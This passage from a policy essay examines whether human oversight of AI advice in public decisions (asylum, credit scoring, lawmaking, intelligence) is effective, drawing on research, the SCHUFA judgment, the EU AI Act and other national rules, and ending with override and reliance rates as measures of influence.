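The scheme has its own difficulties. Suppliers often change their language models, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next, and agencies would have to repeat their tests. Intelligence agencies could hardly publish full accounts of their tools, though a legislative committee with security clearance might review them in private. Elected bodies can also approve bad tools. These problems are reasons to adapt the procedure to the setting, but they do little to justify the usual practice of assuming that oversight will work.

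### Better oversight, or better publicity?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence shows only how people perform without what they need to oversee well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four requirements. They need the means to intervene ("causal power"), enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks ("epistemic access"), command of their own conduct ("self-control"), which fatigue can take away, and the motivation to do the job properly ("fitting intentions"). If tired, untrained people miss errors in a risk score, defenders can attribute the failure to those conditions rather than to human oversight itself.

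These requirements overlap with the five conditions, except that motivation is broader than the absence of a penalty. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent for motivation in the AI Act, because the law deals with what people do rather than what they intend. An agency can still affect motivation by how it organises the work. Participants in the grading workshops wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its results, a meaningful contribution to the process, and contact with other overseers.

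However, if oversight counts as effective only when it meets the requirements, its defenders can attribute every failure to an unmet requirement. To avoid this, an agency would have to show in advance that its overseers meet the requirements and catch errors as a result, which is close to what Green proposes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about order. Many defenders would introduce the tool and then improve the oversight, whereas Green would wait to introduce it until there was evidence that the oversight worked. Introducing the tool first seems reasonable for sorting consultation responses, because staff can redo the sorting, but Green's order is better for asylum claims, because applicants would otherwise suffer the consequences of errors that overseers missed.

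In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that puts a system in the best possible light and leaves out uncomfortable facts about it. They argue that early research on remotely operated machines involved a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a person and the person sent instructions back. Most decision systems have no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means telling her what is going on, usually without expecting her to act. The phrase can therefore describe either someone who controls a machine or someone who only receives its output.

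They also see a legal incentive to use the phrase loosely. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may gain by claiming that a person took part.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions, and whether there is any evidence for it. Norris told Parliament that the asylum tool keeps a human in the loop, which answers neither question. Figures on how often caseworkers correct the summaries would help, but would not be enough by themselves. The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is. Its questions are still useful because a department with good oversight should be able to answer them, while one with nominal oversight probably can't.

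### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off pumps that the reactor needed. News reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. A caseworker who relies on a summary that omits a month in detention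 is in a similar position.

Aviation law comes even closer to the idea of a named decider. For decades, a US regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, even as autopilots have taken over most of the flying. In Elish's view, control has spread to designers and software while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. Naming a public official as the decider without meeting the five conditions would likewise leave that official responsible for decisions they don't fully control.

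Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after highly publicised accidents. If so, an official is more likely to become one after a strike on the wrong building than after years of mistaken asylum refusals, for which perhaps nobody will take the blame. Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often this happens, and she examines public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability.

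Supporters of a responsible human decider can accept most of this if they divide the responsibility. The official would answer for her own judgement, the agency for the training, time and access to evidence it gave her, and the supplier for defects it should have found. Making one named person answer for the result is simpler, but unfair whenever the result depended on something that person could not see or change.

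### An experiment on overseers' sense of responsibility

People may also feel less responsible when an AI system narrows their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. They then had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the available ones. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

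Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and that they understood it less well. Cutting the choice from six actions to two made no significant difference. The groups also did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the system's developer. The results for the AI system are less clear, because the abstract reports no change between groups while the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

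The one-action group also made better and faster choices than the others. Its members could accept or reject the AI's suggestion, which is roughly level 5 on the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, and they rejected it only about 3% of the time. People thus felt least responsible in the arrangement that produced the best results, which is a problem for anyone hoping that a human decider will provide both accuracy and responsibility. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and they warn against "pseudo-choices" that only look meaningful.

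Their own data make that warning more serious. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with two options felt more responsible for it than those with one. They may have been responding to the appearance of a choice, or they may also have been thinking of earlier flights, when their own mistakes had crashed the drone. The participants were not experts, faced no real consequences and rated only their own sense of responsibility, so the experiment cannot show whom a court or a newspaper would blame. But if the appearance of a choice is enough, an agency could make its officials feel responsible by adding a second button, and the officials' belief that they are in charge would be weak evidence that they are in charge.

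## The case for wide use of AI advice

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that had been very good at identifying defective water pipes. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the city dropped the tool under pressure from the community, and that the people who made the choices instead found defective pipes far less often.

Supporters of wide use suspect that losses like this are common and that hardly anyone notices them. Someone whom a machine wrongly refuses can complain. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose case Huq also retells, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. But a family whose bad pipe stays in the ground never learns that a tool would have found it. A fair assessment of a restriction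 has to count both kinds of harm.

The most developed arguments for wide use of AI advice come from two American law professors, Eugene Volokh and Aziz Huq. Both defend letting machines decide some cases, not just advise on them. If they are right, a general ban on AI advice is very hard to justify.

### Judging the opinion, not its author

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that an AI judge should be evaluated by the quality of its opinions, not by whether it reasons as a person does. He wrote this as a thought experiment, when he could still say that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity.

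His test is a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. An AI program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks. A panel of about ten experts assesses the results without knowing which came from the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. It doesn't have to match the best performers, since not everyone it would replace does. A program proposed for a supreme court, however, would have to match experienced appellate judges.

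The experts would judge each legal opinion by whether it persuaded them that its result was right. Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as the test because judging correctness would first require agreement on what makes a ruling fair or wise, and lawyers disagree about that. For questions of fact, the contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later.

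Volokh would have AI systems advise judges before becoming judges themselves. Many judges have staff attorneys who draft opinions and recommend results. An AI system in that job could write the best opinion it can for each possible result, then recommend the one most likely to persuade. If judges found that they almost never had to correct it, Volokh would promote it to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner and stops reviewing every brief. He also thinks prejudice is easier to find in a program than in a person, because a tester can give a program the same case twice, changing only a witness's race and clearing its memory in between, which nobody can do reliably with a human judge.

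Volokh directly challenges the arguments from mercy and from judgement. If a blind panel finds a machine's sentences wiser and more compassionate than a judge's, he sees no reason to mind that the machine feels nothing. But the panel judges only the opinions, so someone who believes that the state owes a defendant a hearing from an equal can accept all its findings and still object.

The persuasion test can miss omissions, since an asylum decision that leaves out the applicant's month in detention may still read well. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of practice, but that practice won't help them notice an omitted fact if they never saw the record. The panel would therefore need the whole record, which would make the test slower but still usable.

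Contested values are a more serious problem. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted and leave out the rest, and that this changes the decision. A model might predict very accurately which families will come to a child-protection agency's attention again. The agency would still have to decide how much risk justifies taking a child from its parents, and it might stop discussing that once it got used to relying on the predictions.

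Volokh answers that the choice of panel can be political. Elected leaders could pick the evaluators, or voters could elect them, and rival programs with different legal philosophies would win under different panels. This is consistent, but it returns the contested judgement to people, who make it when they choose the panel. For a bill, the closest equivalent to such a panel is parliament. Volokh also suggests that an all-human council could review the few cases that depend on society's most important values, which would leave the AI chief justice with perhaps 90% of the job.

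### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq examines the possible justifications for a right to a human decision, such as the EU's protection against solely automated decisions, and finds none sufficient, at least for high-volume decisions where agencies have good records of past cases.

He thinks a machine-learning tool will often make fewer mistakes than people at a task both can do. A 2016 study he cites estimated that machine-led decisions at arraignment could cut repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%, although other researchers doubt that anyone can predict an individual's violence. People are also inconsistent, so similar bail or asylum cases can end differently depending on who hears them.

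Huq is just as sceptical of the objection about dignity. When a claimant goes before a busy official, a powerful stranger examines her failings and may simply dislike her. Huq suggests that people on welfare, who already face considerable stigma, might find a machine less humiliating. He offers this only as a possibility, and it presumably depends on the person. He also points out that officials often act without giving reasons, while a tool's designers have to settle their reasons in advance when they choose its data and its goal.

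He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality, which critics care about most, for later work.

Under the first right, a person reviews the claimant's file again, while under the second, the agency treats her complaint as evidence about the tool, which it has to correct for everyone. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* uses school grades to explain why individual appeals can backfire. If mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and fallible reviewers raise some of them, the appeals add errors and favour the rich. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* defends Huq with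 a related argument that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to correct.

That argument supports auditing tools, but it doesn't help a claimant who needs her benefits this month. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) decides who needs more than a rule that works well on average by considering how closely the rule fits the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. On that approach, a rule good enough for sorting routine letters may not be good enough for refusing asylum.

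AI advice can also reduce errors on average while increasing them for one group. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims, 100 of them from speakers of a language that its AI tool handles badly. Without the tool, officials get 10% of claims wrong in both groups, or 100 in total. With it, they get 5% of the majority's claims wrong (45) and 25% of the minority's (25). Total errors fall from 100 to 70, so the tool would pass a test that compared only averages, even though errors on the minority's claims rise from 10 to 25.

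Huq agrees that such patterns raise serious concerns, particularly when they reinforce an existing hierarchy, but he does not think accuracy is the right way to approach them. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because false alarms can be measured either as the share of harmless people whom a tool flags as dangerous or as the share of flagged people who turn out to be harmless. When two groups offend at different rates, equalising one measure between them generally makes the other unequal. He adds that going back to human deciders doesn't solve the problem, because they may make more errors, and those errors can fall unevenly too.

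In the example above, however, going back to officials would help the minority a lot. His reply works only where officials are at least as bad as the tool for the group in question, and an agency can find that out only by counting errors separately for each group. If the tool fails one group, the agency could restrict its use for that group and keep it for everyone else.

Huq himself accepts that machines should not decide where there is too little past data, where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision has an ethical or other normative element. He thinks much of what courts do has such an element. He also distinguishes predicting from blaming. If a court found people liable because of statistics about others like them, behaving well would not protect them, so the threat of liability would no longer deter anyone.

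The right Huq proposes would also require much of the evidence that Green wants, but Green would bar a tool's use until that evidence exists. Huq does not think the flaws of today's tools are enough reason to go back to human deciders, who have flaws too.

### Legislators with small staffs

A ministry that proposes a bill has its own lawyers, economists and statisticians, and a large company can hire similar experts to lobby against it. An ordinary member of parliament may have only a handful of assistants and has to vote on pensions one day and fisheries the next. An AI adviser could compare a bill with existing law, turn a rough idea into a draft amendment or suggest questions for the minister.

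Volokh makes the same kind of argument about people who cannot afford lawyers. He thinks technology is the only realistic way to greatly widen access to such expensive services, and he expects big companies to pay for the tools first and everyone else to benefit later. Applied to parliaments, the argument is that under a ban on AI, members would go on relying on the ministry's briefing and the lobbyist's draft rather than start thinking for themselves. This is probably the strongest practical argument, because the usual alternative to AI advice is advice from someone with a stake in the vote.

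But ministries and lobbyists can use AI too, and they have more resources to use it with. Huq warns that machine learning favours organisations with a lot of data and computing power, and these organisations tend to be powerful already. If AI helps a member write ten amendments and a lobbyist write a thousand, the member is worse off than before. Even so, a parliament's ban would bind its own members and not the lobbyists, so this imbalance looks more like a reason to give parliaments good tools than to forbid them.

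Disagreements about values limit the argument more. When a member asks AI for the main objections to a bill, no one can score the selection for accuracy, because people disagree about which objections are the main ones. The shortage of staff is a good reason to let AI compare texts and find precedents, which a staff member can check, but a much weaker reason to let it recommend how to vote.

### Analysts and their rivals

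Intelligence agencies collect more than their analysts can read, and their rivals will use AI whether or not they do. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, makes this case in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra. The two groups found that managers had banned or severely limited generative AI, or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. They called the managers' concerns "well-founded at present", but urged managers to plan for what the tools would be able to do in three to five years, especially since adversaries would be using them.

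On this view, caution also carries risks. An analyst who gathers evidence by hand may miss the one report that contradicts her conclusion. AI may also find patterns that no person can verify, and an agency must then either act on something it cannot check or ignore it and risk an intelligence failure. SCSP suggests that agencies treat the system somewhat like a human source, judging its reliability from its record, corroborating its findings with other sources and having people spot-check samples. Ratcliffe took the same position for the CIA in 2026 when he refused to wait for a risk-free approach.

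The argument from rivalry could justify any use of AI. SCSP presents the central question as how much transparency to sacrifice for "decision advantage", but a rival may always be willing to sacrifice more. If a rival's use of AI summaries is enough reason to adopt them, then its use of AI recommendations is enough reason to adopt those, and eventually to adopt systems that act without approval. The argument also requires the premise that the particular use improves the agency's judgement, and a rival's adoption is not evidence that it does. A rival whose analysts trust a bad tool has harmed itself, and copying it would be a mistake.

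Volokh expects the benefits of AI in security work to be "too great to forgo", particularly when adversaries have it, but he warns that opponents could hack these systems or exploit their glitches. One program may also handle far more cases than one official, so an opponent would gain more by corrupting the program than by bribing the official.

The argument is strongest for material that nobody would otherwise read. A mediocre machine translation of an intercepted call is better than none, as long as analysts know that it is mediocre. The argument is weaker for filtering what analysts already read. Practitioners at the workshops warned that an overly precise filter would remove the loosely related reports from which analysts build their expertise. Participants also wanted to keep people in control, which they considered essential for getting analysts to accept the tools at first. That reason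 could stop applying once analysts are used to the tools, even if the tools still make errors.

### What a ban drives out of sight

An official with a deadline probably has a chatbot on her phone, and if her agency forbids AI, she may paste her notes into the chatbot anyway and tell no one. The agency then has no record of what she asked, no chance to test the system she used and no control over where the notes went. If the agency approved a tool, it could keep logs, require links to sources and choose a version it has tested. Some members of parliaments already seem to use AI-written text without saying so. A ban also puts honest staff at a disadvantage, because colleagues who ignore it can finish their work sooner.

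Still, a harmful practice doesn't become acceptable because a ban drives it out of sight, and nobody proposes legalising bribes on those grounds. How much hidden use a ban produces also depends on the setting. An intelligence agency can keep consumer chatbots off its classified networks and phones out of its secure rooms, while a parliament has little control over what a member does at home. Permission may also increase total use, if colleagues who had never used AI take up the approved tool, and that is an improvement only if someone reads the logs.

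The argument therefore supports giving staff an approved tool for permitted tasks and making it safe for them to admit what they have used. It does not show that those tasks should include recommendations in asylum cases.

### Evidence that would justify a limit

Someone who defends wide use because of its results should be able to say which results would change their mind, and Volokh mostly does. If AI could apply precise rules but failed his test on vague standards such as reasonableness, he would have people revise its drafts wherever standards apply. He would also compare the machine's unedited work with work that a person had edited, and keep the editor only where a panel could tell the difference. He makes adequate protection against hacking a condition, so he would presumably suspend the system if a particular phrase reliably won cases. He also allows that public refusal to accept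 AI judges may be reason enough to reject them, whether or not the public's reasons are good.

AI advice should be judged by comparing officials who have the tool with officials who don't. A system that outperforms officials on its own can still make their decisions worse if they follow its advice when it is wrong. Supporters of wide use should accept a limit if officials with the tool make more serious errors overall, or if errors rise for an identifiable group and the agency cannot correct them.

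The practical arguments need separate tests. If members who used AI advice drifted towards the positions of the ministry or the supplier, the argument based on members' small staffs would be much weaker. Intelligence agencies could plant warnings and deceptions in an exercise and check whether analysts with the tool missed more of the warnings or believed more of the deceptions. Forecasts are easier to score because they can eventually be compared with what happened. An agency could also audit its staff for hidden use before and after it introduced an approved tool. If secret use stayed the same while total use doubled, the tool would not have reduced secret use as claimed.

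## When advice becomes a decision

People who disagree about how widely to use AI advice still need a way to distinguish advice from a decision. A rule that reserves sentencing to judges is useless if a system that only "recommends" sentences determines them in practice, and a promise that an official decides means little unless someone can check that the official did. Legislators and courts have used different tests to make this distinction. Some are based on the person's contribution and others on the machine's, so an official who signs whatever a tool produces may pass one test and fail another.

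### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this is a prohibition, because it applies even if nobody invokes it. It does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

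Companies generally assumed that Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, did not apply if a person took the last step, according to *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024), which introduces and reprints the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2023. That judgment, usually known as SCHUFA, made the assumption much less safe.

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA about a woman the court calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing business confidentiality.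 It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. For the third condition, they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person.

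Their main worry was a gap in protection. Anyone who makes automated decisions of this kind has to give the people affected meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe OQ that information. The bank might owe it to her, but generally couldn't provide it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Dividing the work between an adviser and a decider would have left her unable to get an explanation from either.

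Noguera's introduction says that a bank employee made the final decision, but the judgment mentions no employee. Under the court's reasoning, an employee's involvement would probably not have changed the result, because the score was itself the automated decision. The bank's conduct mattered only because it gave the score its effect. An adviser can therefore make a decision under Article 22 even when someone else issues the final one.

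On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that the same reasoning applied to many AI systems, including those that pre-sort applications or suggest which patients would suit a medical study. For such a suggestion not to count as a decision, it said, the person who decides needs expertise, enough time and the ability to override the system (Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023)). These are close to three of the five conditions for a responsible human decider. The authority's reading is plausible, but the judgment concerned only credit scores.

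### Who has to prove that the score mattered?

Under the SCHUFA test, the same credit score can be a decision at one bank and advice at another. Nathan Genicot, who wrote the Verfassungsblog article, points out that a credit agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't know how each client will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, no matter how anyone uses the scores later.

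German courts have also disagreed about what proof is needed that a score influenced a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that in 2024 the regional court in Leipzig found an abstract risk that a score would determine the outcome sufficient, and that SCHUFA planned to appeal such rulings. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumed that a company paying for scores lets them decisively influence its decisions, unless someone proves otherwise. Appeal courts have been stricter. In June 2025, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. A month later, OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) refused an injunction to a claimant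 who had not shown that any decision rested decisively on the score.

The strict approach is a problem for rejected applicants, who can't see the bank's files. Bayreuth's presumption requires the better-informed side to produce the evidence, but paying for a score shows only that a company finds it useful, not that it follows the score nearly every time. A claimant against a public agency would face the same difficulty as the applicant. She could prove that the agency uses a tool, but only the agency would know how often its officials disagree with the tool.

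### The enforcement of 2025

The clearest application of SCHUFA so far comes from Austria. In October 2023 a service company applied for an energy contract on a customer's behalf. Within about a minute he received a welcome email and another email refusing him because of his credit rating. The energy supplier had automatically requested a score from KSV1870, a credit agency. The customer said his score was 403, and a letter from the supplier suggested that it refused anyone who scored 400 or more (higher scores are worse).

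KSV1870 argued that its score was a "simple recommendation" and that it had no say in whom the supplier accepted. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), rejected this because the score had been a decisive criterion for the refusal, and perhaps the only one. It found that KSV1870 had breached Article 22 and prohibited it from scoring this customer for automated decisions without his consent.

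The supplier's refusal was also an automated decision, but the authority considered it lawful. The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. Spending 30 minutes on each of even 6,000 applications would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees, so the authority accepted that automation was necessary for entering into contracts. KSV1870 could not use that exception because it had no contract with the customer and was not seeking one. KSV1870, the adviser, had therefore broken the prohibition and the supplier had not, although both had broken their duties to inform the customer. The ruling was not final, and noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the customer, expected appeals.

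The supplier's argument about volume would appeal to any agency with a backlog. But asylum and benefits claims are not applications for a contract, so a public agency would normally need a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards. A legislature would therefore at least have to consider whether to allow them.

In the same month, Hamburg's authority announced a €492,000 fine on a financial company, which accepted it. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company failed to explain the refusals properly when the customers asked (HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025)). The blog datenschutz notizen presents both this case and the Austrian one as enforcement of SCHUFA. But the Hamburg case is much weaker evidence of that, because nobody in it claimed to be only an adviser and the authority punished the poor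 explanations.

OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In November 2025, seven years after her complaint, the court held that SCHUFA must explain the factors and weighting behind her credit score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

Austria's public employment service won a legal dispute over a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, before its national launch, and the dispute that followed was about whether it would significantly influence staff (The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*). The service instructed advisers to discuss with jobseekers their potential and obstacles and to record any explicit disagreement, and the system did not consider matters such as motivation, debt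 and housing (the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023)). In September 2025 a federal court found the system compatible with the GDPR and confirmed that advisers kept full authority to decide (Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025)).

By then the service had deleted the data and the project was over. Because the system never launched nationally, the court had to rely largely on how advisers were supposed to use it. Good instructions are some evidence that the advisers would have decided for themselves, but the energy supplier's one-minute refusal is much better evidence that no person made that decision.

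### "Preparatory tasks" in the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk list includes tools that help authorities examine asylum applications or help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider can claim the exemption if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or performs "a preparatory task to an assessment". The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

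The last rule excludes most scoring tools from the exemption, because predicting how a particular person will behave is profiling. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for tools that search, translate or summarise. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, include indexing files and translating initial documents as examples of preparatory tasks. They define material influence as an impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome.

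A summary of an asylum interview could fall on either side of this line. It prepares the caseworker's assessment, but a summary that leaves out a month in detention can also change the outcome, and it is not entirely clear how to classify a preparatory task that does that. The provider makes the first assessment, based on the system's intended purpose, and has to document it before selling the system. At that point, the provider can't know whether caseworkers in a busy office will stop opening the transcript.

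Falling outside the exemption is also less serious than breaching Article 22, because the system then only has to meet the duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight under Article 14. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so this test won't help with most intelligence analysis.

### Meaningful involvement, assistance and principal basis

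The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The new test is a clear improvement on "solely" alone, because someone who only presses a button isn't meaningfully involved. But the statute doesn't define "meaningful", so it's unclear whether a caseworker who spends four minutes with a summary is involved enough.

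The UK also changed the rules for decisions that fail the test. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including information about health, religion and political opinions. Asylum claims usually contain a lot of this information, so whether an AI's output counts as advice or a decision still has serious consequences there.

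Canada largely avoids the problem. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in an administrative decision or a related assessment, so a federal department can't escape the rules by calling its tool an aid. The department has to assess the likely impact, and its duties increase with that impact. The problem returns in high-risk cases, because a person must make the final decision and the department has to know whether the person really made it. The directive binds departments, so it doesn't govern how members of parliament or judges use AI.

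US federal agencies classify AI uses by how the output contributes to a decision. Under a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. High-impact uses require testing before launch, an impact assessment and continued monitoring, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The word "a" is helpful because it includes outputs that are used alongside other evidence. A risk score would often qualify, but a search tool that left out the most important document probably wouldn't, because nobody would call the search results a basis for the decision. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

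### Pintarich and the missing mental process

Australia's best-known case raises the possibility that an agency can send out a result that nobody decided on. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 a tax officer entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. The letter described this amount as including interest. Mr Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because the officer had never decided to waive it.

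In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that making a decision normally requires reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it outwardly. The tax office's letter was not a decision because nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt as machines take over work that people used to do, and that it would be unfair to let the agency disown its letter. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

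In practice, the majority's test protected the agency, although its emphasis on human judgement should appeal to anyone who wants to reserve some judgements to people. Australians usually need a "decision" to challenge in court, so an agency that automated everything could argue that it had made none. Some statutes prevent this in their own fields. Under the Migration Act, for example, a decision made by an authorised computer program counts as the minister's own. Treating the decision as the minister's allows courts to review it, but doesn't show whether a person exercised any judgement.

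| Test | What brings an AI output under the rule | Scope | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | A third party "draws strongly" on an automated score | Significant effects on individuals | Depends on conduct the supplier may not know about |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system profiles people or materially influences outcomes | Uses on the high-risk list | The provider judges the intended use in advance |
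| UK, 2025 Act | No "meaningful human involvement" | Significant decisions about individuals | "Meaningful" has no definition in the statute |
| Canada's directive | The system "assists or replaces" human judgement | Administrative decisions by federal departments | Includes most tools without showing who decided |
| US memorandum | The output is "a principal basis" for the decision | Federal agencies, except national security systems | Misses tools that only select the evidence |
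| *Pintarich* | A person reached a conclusion and expressed it | Judicial review in Australia | An automated result may not count as a decision |

### Core and ancillary uses in rule-making

Nearly all these tests concern decisions about individuals. A bill affects everyone, so it isn't a decision about any one person. Lawmaking isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list either, where the heading on democratic processes covers courts, dispute resolution and elections.

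Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, propose sorting AI uses in lawmaking and regulation by how close they are to the decision. "Core" uses are part of the decision-making. They include drafting laws and amendments, finding rules that a government might repeal, and analysing responses to consultations. "Ancillary" uses, such as transcribing debates, translating documents and summarising bills, only support the administration. "Quasi-core" uses, such as grouping similar amendments and estimating the effects of a planned regulation, fall between the two and can become either.

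They propose different safeguards for each category. Core uses would need oversight by people with different kinds of expertise, transparency, explanations of how the system reached its output, and public datasets. Transparency and public datasets should be enough for quasi-core uses. A public register would cover ancillary uses.

There are good reasons to treat the sorting of consultation responses as more sensitive than the grouping of amendments. A system that combines different groups of respondents could make a minority opinion look like the majority's, and few people would ever check. Grouping amendments is also risky, because two with similar wording can have very different legal effects, but a member is likely to complain if staff treat their amendment as a duplicate.

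The ancillary category is less convincing. It includes a French language model that prepares memoranda on legislative proposals for meetings between ministries, and some people at those meetings may read nothing else. It also includes an Argentinian experiment in predicting which parliamentary committee should handle a bill, a choice Bresciani and Palmirani would leave to people. Rangone and Megale do say the classification should depend on a case-by-case assessment. Their categories are therefore most useful as a first guess, which a parliament should revise if members come to depend on a supposedly ancillary tool.

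The AI Act also has a loophole similar to the old reading of "solely". Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Rangone and Megale think this duty could reach published laws and consultation results. If it does, a parliament could avoid disclosure with almost any human review.

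### Two rates that measure influence

Expressions such as "draws strongly", "materially influencing" and "meaningful" partly describe how officials behave, which an agency can measure. The most common measure is the override rate, the share of all cases in which the final decision departs from the AI's recommendation. The reliance rate, which is harder to obtain, is how often officials switch to the AI's view when their own first view differed from it.

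The two can give very different impressions. For example, two offices might each decide 1,000 cases using a tool that recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First view differed from the tool | 120 | 30 |
| Official switched to the tool's view | 90 | 0 |
| Final decision departed from the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 30 / 1,000 = 3% | 30 / 1,000 = 3% |
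| Reliance rate | 90 / 120 = 75% | 0 / 30 = 0% |

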